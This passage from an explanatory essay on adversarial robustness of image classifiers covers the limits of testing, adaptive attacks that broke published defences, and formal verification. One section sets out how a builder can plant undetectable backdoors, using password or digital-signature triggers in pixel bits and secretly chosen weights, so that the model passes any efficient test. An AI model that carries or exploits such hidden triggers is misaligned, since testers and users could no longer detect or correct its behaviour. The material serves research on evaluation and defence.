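where λ sets how much the maps matter. Drew Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 that attacks on networks trained in this way needed more visible changes and altered parts of the image that people use. Such attacks are more likely to change people's answers too, which would leave less disagreement. Neither method guarantees this for a particular image, since a network can look at the right part of a picture and still give it the wrong label.

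When a network is trained on a larger and more varied collection of images, fewer photographs are unusual for it. CLIP's results on ImageNet-A, described earlier, suggest that this helps. But the experiments with GPT, Claude and Gemini models show that more data doesn't remove the weakness to deliberate attacks. An attacker can still look for changes that the training images did not cover.

### Do human-like representations go with robustness?

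Training on similarity judgements changes a network's internal representations, in the hope that its answers will improve as well. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, gave a theoretical reason to expect this, with a twist. They describe a representation by its answers to questions of the form "Is picture i more like picture j than like picture k?" Let ε here be the share of these questions on which a network and a person give different answers. If the person teaches the network about a new object through such answers, each one carries

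C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information, and the network needs 1/C times as many answers as a perfectly aligned one. At ε = 0.1 it needs about 1.9 times as many, and at ε = 0.4 about 34 times as many. At ε = 0.5 the answers carry no information. But at ε = 0.9 it needs only 1.9 times as many again, because a network that knows most answers are reversed can simply flip them. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, with the worst learning at medium alignment.

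The researchers tested this with 491 networks and over 425,000 human similarity judgements. They measured alignment by the correlation between a network's similarity scores and people's. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, for the five most aligned networks, the five closest to average alignment and the five least aligned.

| Test set | Most aligned | Average | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
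| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 59.9 | 10.3 | 30.9 |
| Renditions, such as paintings and toys | 61.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| Sketches | 48.1 | 26.9 | 38.1 |

The scores do follow a U-shape, but each figure comes from only five networks and isn't corrected for their accuracy on ordinary photographs. Across all 491 networks, after correcting for that accuracy, the correlation between these scores and distance from average alignment was at most 0.24, which corresponds to less than 6 per cent of the variation. Sucholutsky and Griffiths claim the U-shape only for learning from few examples and for shifts such as sketches, not for ImageNet-A.

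The curve also matches the theory less closely than it appears to. The theory puts the low point where a network gives people's answer to half of the questions, while the test put it at the average alignment of the 491 networks. A network with representations unrelated to people's would match their answers on about half of the questions, so few trained networks are likely to fall below that level. The good scores at low alignment may have a simpler cause. All the networks from one family, BEiT, had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, perhaps because of how their designers trained them.

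Sucholutsky and Griffiths use "adversarial" only for the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) studied deliberate attacks in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*. They took 118 networks and 106 tests from Brain-Score, a public collection that compares networks with brain recordings and human behaviour and also includes engineering tests, such as accuracy on distorted images. They attacked the networks with AutoAttack. A later version of the paper used 144 networks and 105 tests. The table shows the percentage of the variation in robust accuracy that each average score explained in the later version.

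| Average score | ε = 0.25/255 | ε = 0.5/255 | ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to brain recordings | 9.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Similarity to human behaviour | 5.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Engineering tests | 19.4 | 7.4 | 2.3 |

The researchers kept the budgets small, with the largest only a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet, because most of the networks would otherwise have scored close to zero. At 1/255, none of the three averages had a statistically significant relationship with robust accuracy. A network's average similarity to people is therefore almost no help in predicting how well it withstands attacks.

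Some individual tests correlated better with robustness. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to respond to natural textures more like the early visual areas of the brain, and to choose an object's shape when shape and texture conflicted. With over a hundred tests, about five would pass the usual threshold for significance by chance alone, so a single correlation is weak evidence, though several related tests gave similar results. Some of the networks were also adversarially trained, which may have produced both their robustness and their preference for shape. In that case, training a network to prefer shapes would not necessarily make it robust.

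## Why can testing not establish agreement on every input?

Suppose somebody trained a classifier that gave people's answer on every unambiguous image. No practical amount of testing could confirm that they had succeeded. The argument for this has five steps:

1. There are far too many unambiguous images to test one by one.
2. A random sample can limit how often the model disagrees with people, but never to zero.
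3. Answers on tested images don't settle the answers on the images between them.
4. A search for disagreements can miss some that exist.
5. For some models, no practical search would find them.

The first step is simple arithmetic, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it alone.

### Too many images to check

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, each with 256 possible levels, so there are 256 to the power 150,528 possible images, or about 10 to the power 362,507. A computer that had tested a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10²⁶ by now.

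Even the images that people recognise are too numerous to test. A small CIFAR-10 photograph has about 10 to the power 3,780 variants within 8/255, as counted earlier, and if the photograph is clear, most of them are clear too.

Each test also needs a human answer. When researchers make small changes to a photograph, they usually reuse its original label, which sometimes no longer fits. If the picture is new, a person has to look at it and label it.

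A tester can sometimes know a model's answer to every image without testing them all. Suppose the tester knows that the model's score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values plus a constant. The scores for 3,073 well-chosen images are then enough to work out the weights and the constant, and so the model's answer to any image. Deep networks are far more complicated, but their weights still define their answers exactly. Nobody has a formula for people's answers, so even a researcher who knew everything about the model would have to ask people what they see.

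### What a faultless random sample proves

Let p be the share of images from some source D on which the model and people disagree. If researchers test n images drawn independently from D, the chance that they see no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a faultless result 5 per cent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

So the disagreement rate is at most about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 operations. A surgeon who has operated on 100 patients without cutting the bile duct can't rule out a risk of 3 per cent.

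If a classifier agrees with people on all 10,000 test images, the upper limit on its rate of disagreement is 0.03 per cent. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million images without a disagreement, each labelled by people. At the 51 judgements per image in *CIFAR-10H*, that is about 153 million judgements from about 770,000 participants. Asking one person per image would reduce this to three million judgements, but if people click the wrong label once in a thousand times, those slips alone would produce about 3,000 false disagreements.

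Even then, the limit would not be zero. A service that classifies a billion photographs a day could disagree with people on a thousand of them and still be within a limit of one in a million.

Goodfellow and Papernot state in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that testing gives only a lower bound on failures, while security requires an upper bound. This is consistent with the 3/n rule, because the rule gives an upper bound on the *rate* of failure on images from D, while Goodfellow and Papernot are counting the inputs that cause failure. A tester who finds seven such inputs knows that there are at least seven, but even if the failure rate on D is low, there could be an enormous number of others that D hardly ever produces.

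The rule also requires that nobody has used the test images to adjust the model, and it does not cover images from another source. Suppose overturned vehicles appear in one photograph in 100,000 from D. A test of 10,000 photographs then has a 90 per cent chance of containing none. If a rescue service adopts the model and one in a hundred of its photographs shows an overturned vehicle, the model could be wrong on all of those even though it made no errors in the test. An attacker can send only images on which the model fails.

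*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves a more general result about models whose behaviour depends on a hidden context. If testers can expect at most about one of their tests to fall in the dangerous context, they can't reliably estimate the risk in use from the model's answers. This holds even if they choose each test based on earlier answers.

### Between the tested images

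Testing one image could also establish the model's answers on nearby untested images if its logits changed slowly enough from one image to the next. Suppose the model's highest logit on a tested image exceeds the next highest by m, and its lead over any other logit shrinks by at most L per unit of distance from that image. The model then gives the same answer to every image closer than m/L. If people also give the same answer to all of these images, the one test shows whether the model agrees with people on all of them.

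For the linear model described earlier, with 150,528 weights of size 0.01, the neighbourhood is tiny. Changing every value by t can move the score by about 1,505t, so a score of 3 guarantees the answer only for changes of up to 0.002 per value. That is half a brightness step, and an image file cannot record a change smaller than one step.

Larger neighbourhoods wouldn't help much, because the number of tests grows so fast with the number of dimensions. A grid with 10 steps along each of d directions has 10ᵈ points. The highest estimate given earlier for the dimension of CIFAR-10 photographs is roughly 20, and a grid in 20 directions requires 10²⁰ tests, which would take more than 3,000 years at a billion a second. That grid would still miss most attacks, which can change an image in any of 3,072 directions. A grid covering all of these directions would have about 10⁹²⁵ points, even with just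 two levels for each value.

Networks trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images classify nearly all new photographs from the same source correctly, so they do carry answers over from some images to others. But they do so only on average over D, and the attacks described earlier still find errors within 8/255 of almost every photograph.

Researchers can state the required regularity exactly. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) uses a definition from Guy Katz and colleagues, under which a classifier is globally robust in a region if any two inputs at most δ apart receive scores that differ by less than ε. (Here ε limits the change in the score, not in the pixels.) This is a claim about every pair of inputs in the region, so testers would need a mathematical proof of it before they could use it to draw conclusions about untested inputs.

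### Searching for disagreements

Testers can search for failures instead of waiting for a random sample to hit one. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes searches for situations in which game-playing agents fail. The searches took minutes to find failures that random testing would have taken days to find or missed altogether. Some agents that matched people's average performance at navigating mazes failed completely on surprisingly simple ones.

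An attack on a classifier is a search of this kind. Anyone can check a successful attack by running the model on the altered image, measuring the change and asking people what they see. If the model's answer has changed but people with time to look still agree on the original one, the model does not agree with people on every input. When an attack fails, there may be no such image within the allowed change, or the attack may have missed it.

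*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that it is generally computationally intractable to prove that no change within the budget alters a network's answer. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on the true value.

How far this bound lies above the true value depends on the attack. To save time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out one of AutoAttack's attacks, cut the number of steps from 100 to 40 and used a quarter of the test images. It reports accuracies about 0.5 per cent higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. The difference is small, but it could be measured only because somebody had already run the stronger version.

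*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result that a collection of attacks achieved on the same models. This shows which attacks are weak, but if every attack in the collection misses the same failures, the best of them will still get a high score.

Researchers have often thought a defence was strong because they tested it with weak attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Anish Athalye and colleagues later got past seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference, and Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen that they examined from 2018 to 2020. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective.

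These were not random samples of defences, and adversarial training has held up much better. But given this record, a published result of "no successful attack" is weak evidence that a defence works, especially a new kind of defence.

### A defence that passed its authors' tests

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, obtains class scores from several layers of a network, and combines them with a voting rule called CrossMax, designed to limit the influence of any one layer. The defence did well against AutoAttack. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan changed an image until the network assigned it to a chosen class, the result also looked somewhat like that class to people, as often happens with robust networks.

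In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained networks with the defense's original code and attacked them. The table gives percentage accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 test images at a perturbation budget of 8/255. From the fourth row to the sixth, each attack builds on the one before.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9 |
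| AutoAttack | 61.8 |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0 |
| Built on a version that averages the layers' scores | 32.6 |
| Gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5 |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3 |
| Best result of this attack and a second one | 10.9 |

The defence was the same in every row. Its random noise and voting rule made the gradients a poor guide to nearby errors, so attacks that followed the gradients directly missed some of those errors. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9 per cent under AutoAttack to 13.6 per cent under a stronger attack. The lower figures are also upper bounds, because a better attack might reduce them again.

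Zhang and colleagues also checked the original test. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. It found one for only 60 per cent of the images, so it was too weak for this kind of network. Such a check can expose a weak attack, but an attack that passes it could still miss failures in the unmodified network.

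The first version of the attackers' report gave even lower accuracies because a bug, which Fort discovered, allowed changes up to ten times larger than the budget. The corrected attack saves the altered images, and a separate program measures the changes and runs the original defence on the images. When an attack fails, no similar check can confirm that no change within the budget would have succeeded.

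The low accuracy doesn't directly measure disagreement with people. Some of the changes visibly resemble the wrong class, such as one that makes a cat look more like a dog, and Zhang and colleagues didn't ask people to label the results. The case still shows how far tests with a standard set of attacks can overestimate robustness. High accuracy against a shared library of attacks can't conclusively show that a defence is strong, because a new defence may happen to block exactly those attacks. Goodfellow and Papernot had written that it would, and had hoped that such a library would prevent overestimates.

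Another defence misleads attackers by altering the scores a model returns. Its makers claimed that it would withstand attacks adapted to it, but *Dashed Line Defense* reports that a simple adapted attack cut accuracy from 61.7 to 41.5 per cent.

Attacks may also come to require less human effort. Carlini and colleagues had language models write attacks on published defences without human help. Their best system succeeded 21 per cent of the time on the defences' original code. Those systems date from early 2025, and more recent ones would probably do better. A model's measured robust accuracy can therefore fall years after its release, even if the model has not changed.

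### Models built to pass every practical test

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that skill and computing time do not guarantee that testers will find every failure if a model's builder wants to hide something. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants a secret way to change the model's answers, called a backdoor, and the bank wants to test for one.

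The simplest backdoor is a password. An image classifier could read the lowest bit of each of 256 chosen pixel values, give whatever answer the builder wants if those bits match the password, and otherwise classify the image normally. Writing the password into a picture changes each value by at most one brightness step, which nobody would see. A tester who doesn't know the password would match it by chance about once in 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or roughly 10⁷⁷.

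*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) points out two weaknesses of a password. Anyone who reads the model's code can see the password, and anyone who learns it can use it on any input.

Goldwasser and colleagues avoid both weaknesses with digital signatures, which computers use to prove who sent a message. The sender uses a secret key to sign each message. Anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. In the backdoored classifier, the message is most of the image, and the low bits of some pixel values hold the signature. The model contains only the public key. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer its builder chose. A signature copied from one image doesn't work on another.

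Suppose the signature takes up 512 of the 24,576 bits in a CIFAR-sized image, and each message has exactly one valid signature. The builder then controls the classifier's answer on about 10⁷²⁴⁴ images, which are one in 10¹⁵⁴ of all possible images. Any clear photograph can be turned into one of them by changing each pixel value by at most one brightness step.

The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on this assumption. If it holds, an efficient program that can only send inputs to the model and see its answers has a negligible chance of finding even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. A program is "efficient" here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

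Suppose a model gives people's answer on every unambiguous image, and someone makes a copy of it with a signature backdoor. The copy no longer agrees with people on every such image, because its builder can make it call a clear picture of a horse a ship. Yet any efficient test of the two models' answers will almost certainly give the same result for both. A tester therefore can't accept the original based on its answers without also accepting the copy.

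#### When the tester can see the weights

Access to the code doesn't help a tester to forge a signature, but they might notice the part of the model that checks one. For certain simple networks, Goldwasser and colleagues also hide the backdoor from someone who can read every weight. One of these networks has a single hidden layer and classifies an input x by the sign of

Σ_i w_i cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i)),

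where the g_i are lists of random numbers and training sets only the weights w_i. A dishonest builder chooses the g_i so that adding a secret pattern to x shifts each cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(t + π) = −cos(t), every term changes sign, and so does the answer. Without the secret pattern, no efficient program can tell these g_i from ordinary random numbers, provided that certain problems about lattices are as hard as cryptographers believe.

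This result is much narrower than the one for signatures because it covers only networks with one hidden layer and random weights from a known distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the weights of trained networks follow no such known distribution. Anyone who sees one picture with and without the secret pattern can also copy the pattern. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that an attacker without the secret can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in this construction than the backdoor provides. Such a network may well fail an ordinary attack test, even though the test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

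Later work extends the idea to other networks. Kalavasis and colleagues cover any trained network whose owner then scrambles its code with a powerful cryptographic method, but they describe their construction as purely theoretical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports that backdoors in modern networks withstood existing defences in experiments, but does not prove that they are undetectable to someone with full access to the weights.

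Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a builder can hide a backdoor in some deep networks. The first layer must be random and fixed, and must compress the image, while later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. A secret pattern then lets the builder change any input while barely changing the output. The backdoored networks are statistically so close to honestly built ones that even a tester with unlimited computing power would have only a small chance of telling them apart.

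Their theorem implies that honestly trained networks of this kind also contain pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs, and that no efficient program can find these pairs. This resembles excessive invariance, in which a model ignores changes that matter to people. But the theorem concerns distances between outputs, and it doesn't show that people would label the two inputs differently.

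#### What follows for ordinary classifiers

The signature result establishes a limit in principle, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces models like this. Training is unlikely to produce a working signature scheme by accident. In ordinary networks, by contrast, attackers find errors within a few steps.

A buyer can also reduce the risk without testing. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. Another option is to average the model's answers over noisy copies of each input. This neutralises small hidden triggers, but a builder who knows how much noise to expect can design a larger one. All these measures depend on knowing or controlling how the model was built or is run.

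### What tests do support

Testing works well for claims about averages. If a hospital knows what kinds of scan it receives and can draw a fair sample of them, it can use a few thousand labelled scans to estimate how often a model's answers match those of the hospital's doctors. The estimate stays useful for as long as the hospital keeps receiving the same kinds of scan.

Tests also find faults, and every disagreement with people on an unambiguous image is definite evidence of one, however the tester found it. Tests can also rank models, and Bunzel describes RobustBench as the most widely used leaderboard for robustness. Its ranking is sound if AutoAttack comes about equally close to each model's true robust accuracy, but it doesn't always do so. "Ensemble everything everywhere" scored 61.8 per cent under AutoAttack, which would have put it above the leaderboard's average of 53.4 per cent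 for robust CIFAR-10 networks, but the stronger attacks put it far below that average. A fair ranking also needs images that nobody designed to fool one of the models, because the other models will look better on such images.

#### Probabilistic robustness

A model can have errors close to a picture that random changes practically never reach. Probabilistic robustness measures how often a model withstands such random changes, whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst change. For an image x with label y, it is

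PR(x, γ) = probability that f(x + δ) = y,

where δ is a random change of size at most γ. Researchers can estimate it by classifying many noisy copies of x. If the noise is too faint to alter people's answer, they don't need new human labels, so the large samples that the 3/n rule requires become affordable. With 30,000 correct answers out of 30,000, the failure rate for that image and that kind of noise is at most about one in 10,000.

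*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of robustness across 229 models. The table shows results for three versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The noise columns give the average share of noisy copies that each model still classified correctly, counting only images it got right without noise. The other columns cover all test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Noise up to 0.03 per value | Noise up to 0.12 per value | Under AutoAttack |
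|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 0 |
| With random noise | 94.17 | 99.12 | 70.48 | about 0 |
| Adversarial | 83.83 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 46.34 |

The ordinary network keeps nearly all its correct answers under noise of up to 0.03, close to the usual budget of 8/255, but keeps none under attack. Adversarial training improves both probabilistic and adversarial robustness, while training on random noise improves only probabilistic robustness.

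The noise columns leave out images that a model gets wrong without noise, so they make models with low clean accuracy look better than they are. If noise seldom corrects a mistake, the ordinary network is right on about 92.6 per cent of all the copies with the weaker noise, and the adversarially trained one on about 83.5 per cent. With the stronger noise, the figures are about 44.6 and 79.5 per cent. The better choice therefore depends on how much noise there is.

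The two measures can differ enormously. For the invented classifier with the hidden pattern of signs, an attacker who can change each of a typical image's 3,072 values by up to 8/255 can easily reverse the answer. If each value instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the chance of reversing the answer is less than one in 10⁶⁷.

Supporters of the probabilistic measure consider it more practical, because many uses require only that failures be rare. That is reasonable when noise comes from a camera or the weather, provided that the test noise resembles it. But a very low probability of failure offers no protection against an attacker, who doesn't choose changes at random. It also doesn't establish agreement on every input, because even a rare error is a disagreement.

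## What can a mathematical proof establish?

Testing doesn't settle how a model answers images that nobody tried. A mathematical proof can do so for a whole region of images at once, including images that nobody has made. Researchers call the search for such proofs verification, and Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, state the problem in a general form. Given a network f, a condition P on its input and a condition Q on its output, a verifier has to decide whether

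P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every x.

A verifier either proves that every input satisfying a condition P produces an output satisfying a condition Q, or finds a counterexample. For an image x₀ with label y, P usually allows each pixel value to differ from x₀ by at most ε, and Q requires the logit for y to exceed all the others. A proof, called a certificate, shows that the model's answer stays the same for every image in that range. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, one certificate replaces about 10^3,780 separate tests.

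Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which a verifier has found a certificate. Robust accuracy is at least as high as certified accuracy and no higher than the estimates from attacks.

### Following a region through a network

The simplest method, bound propagation, replaces each number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its two hidden units are

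h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),

and they serve as the scores for the first and second class. The function max(0, z), known as ReLU, is a standard building block of neural networks.

The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and at most 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so h₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The difference x₂ − x₁ lies between −0.5 and −0.1, so h₂ is always 0. The first class therefore has the highest score, by at least 0.1, at each of the infinitely many points in the region.

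These ranges are exact, but in deeper networks they usually become too wide, because bound propagation ignores how the values depend on one another. Suppose one layer computes a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, with ranges of 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5. If the next layer computes a − b, bound propagation gives a range of 0 to 0.8. But a − b equals 2x₂, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so the calculated range is twice as wide as the true one. After ten layers like these, with no ReLU to cut off negative values, the ranges would be 32 times too wide.

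In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) got wide ranges from a verification tool, although their network was fairly small, with 234,136 parameters. The network takes a greyscale picture of a Lego road, 112 pixels square, and returns the coordinates of the middle of the track. They used the tool to estimate how far these coordinates could move if every pixel value changed by up to 0.001. The range was 9 to 107 for one coordinate and 19 to 97 for the other. For changes of up to 0.01, both ranges covered the whole picture.

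Bukhari and colleagues attribute this to the network's sensitivity to small changes. However, the tool calculates outer bounds, so the true output may move much less than those bounds allow. Like a failed attack, a failed proof doesn't show whether the network is robust.

Better verifiers store a formula for each value as well as a range. A verifier that knows a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂ can work out that a − b = 2x₂ and get the exact range. ReLU, the function max(0, z), complicates this because it bends at zero, so no single straight line describes it when z can have either sign. Verifiers therefore enclose it between straight lines, as *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains. If z runs from −1 to 1, the upper line goes from 0 at z = −1 to 1 at z = 1, so at z = 0 it allows an output of up to 0.5, although the true output is 0.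 Such errors can build up from layer to layer.

### The cost of an exact answer

A verifier can remove the error at a ReLU unit by splitting the problem into two cases. The unit returns z if z is at least 0, and returns 0 if z is negative, so its output is a straight line in each case. The verifier then recalculates the bounds for each case and splits again wherever they are still too loose. This method, called branch and bound, eventually gives a definite answer, but 30 undecided units can produce more than a billion cases.

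In practice, far fewer subproblems are usually enough. Ren and colleagues report search trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems for five networks that classify digits or CIFAR-10 images. They noticed that the bounds nearly always tighten with each split, so they skipped some intermediate steps and cut the average running time by 17 to 30 per cent.

No exact verification method is likely to be fast on every network. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks exactly is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that is always fast for any NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them.

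Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test problems that show the connection. They start from logic puzzles in which each clause has three parts, such as "a or not b or c", and the solver has to make all the clauses true at once. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1. For this clause, let s = a + (1 − b) + c. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, the expression

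1 − max(0, 1 − s)

equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. Other ReLU units detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The network then has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could also solve every such puzzle quickly.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and the networks people actually train may be easier. The competition gives some idea of how much easier.

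### What verifiers can handle

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The largest network was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters.

We can learn little about large image classifiers from the overall figure. Nearly a third of the problems involved sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. Only 18 problems involved VGG-16, and some of those allowed only one pixel to change. The two vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters each and classified only about 60 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. α,β-CROWN decided 160 of 200 problems on two larger networks for the hundred-class CIFAR-100 within the limit of 100 seconds each, though its developers, who proposed these problems,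 had already removed the images that were easiest to prove.

One set of problems came from networks trained to be easy to verify. Their training included a loss calculated from the propagated ranges, which favours narrow ranges. The table shows the results, in per cent, when α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images.

| Data and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
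|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4 | 60.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7 | 34.6 | 1.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2 | 27.8 | 2.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9 | 28.4 | 4.0 |

The standard network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has a robust accuracy between 35.5 and 36.8 per cent, with only 1.3 per cent of the images undecided. No attack within that budget can push it below 35.5 per cent. But this guarantee comes with much lower accuracy. The certified network gets more than four images in ten wrong even without an attack, whereas the most robust adversarially trained network described earlier has a clean accuracy of 93.6 per cent and an estimated robust accuracy of 75.3 per cent at the same budget.

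A proof also depends on the program that produced it. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect or unsupported result from α,β-CROWN, 94 from the fourth-placed tool and 955 from an unfinished one, whose developer blames a late bug. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none, although it was built in two months with an AI coding assistant. These counts may miss false proofs, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Rounding is another difficulty, because the network runs on rounded numbers but many verifiers treat them as exact.

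A certificate from a sound verifier can rule out failures that no practical test would find. The signature backdoor described earlier lets its builder change the model's answer to any clear photograph by altering each pixel value by at most one brightness step, so no sound verifier can certify that model around a clear photograph at ε = 1/255. A verifier probably couldn't find the counterexample either, because that would require forging a signature, so it would run out of time, as verifiers do on many networks without a backdoor.

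### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing does not require analysing the network's layers, so it works for networks of any size. In the version that Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019, a program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, and classifies the copies. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common label.

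Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer to every image within a distance

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of the original, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function used earlier for errors in noise. If there are only two classes, this becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

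To see why, suppose an attacker moves the image a distance r. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some of them cross into the region where the network gives another label. For a given p_A, the share of copies with the original label falls fastest if the boundary is flat and the image moves straight towards it. Even then, the share is Φ(2.33 − r/σ), which stays above one half until r reaches 2.33σ. The same formula gave only a rough estimate of the distance to the nearest error for an ordinary network, but it is a theorem here because the classifier answers by majority vote.

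The certified region is small for a large image. A change of length 1.16, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, alters each value by about three-quarters of a brightness step. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p_A, but it also makes the copies harder to classify.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent accuracy at a radius of 0.5. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71 per cent by using a ready-made image generator to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. Later methods may do better. But an attacker who changes every value in an ImageNet picture by 4/255 moves it about twelve times as far as the certified radius of 0.5.

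The certificate is also statistical, because the program has to estimate p_A from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p_A is at least 0.993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.2 at σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius rises only to about 1.9. At this level of confidence, up to one certificate in a thousand could be wrong on average. That risk may be acceptable, but the guarantee is weaker than one from a sound exact verifier.

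### No formula for people's answers

Faster verifiers and larger radii would not be enough to prove that a model agrees with people on every unambiguous input. In the form above, P(x) would have to mean that x is unambiguous, and Q that the model's answer equals h(x), the answer people give, but nobody can write down either condition. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that it is extremely hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need a neural network.

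Verification is easier to apply where engineers can state what the network should do. One standard set of problems concerns networks that use five measurements, such as distance and angle, to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Cordeiro and colleagues describe one rule, which forbids the network to report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The rule defines this condition as numerical ranges for the five measurements. In the 2026 competition, three tools decided all 186 of these problems and found 47 violations.

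For images, researchers replace h with the assumption that people would give a labelled picture and everything within ε of it the same label. If that is true and the model labels the original correctly, a certificate proves output alignment throughout the region, even though people have labelled only one picture in it. This is far more than a test can establish, but the result depends on the region chosen.

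A region defined by ε is too small to contain most of the pictures that people would label the same way, such as those showing the object turned, in dimmer light or in another room. Goodfellow and Papernot note that the true region for a class should be larger and much less regular in shape. A region can also be too large, if it contains images that people would label differently. A certificate then guarantees that the model disagrees with people about those images.

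The proof also covers only the chosen images and small changes to them. Certificates for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would not cover a new photograph, which would almost certainly differ from each of them by more than 8/255 in at least one pixel. A user could run the verifier on the new photograph, but without a human label, the certificate would show only that the model's answer is stable, not that it is correct.

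Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a specification should ideally cover all the inputs a network will receive in use, but that these inputs usually have no precise mathematical definition. Small regions around the training images are the usual approximation. They see no reason to require any particular behaviour on inputs outside normal use. That is sensible for many engineering purposes, but the universal claim also covers clear pictures that no camera would normally take, and attackers can supply those.

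### Better descriptions of what to prove

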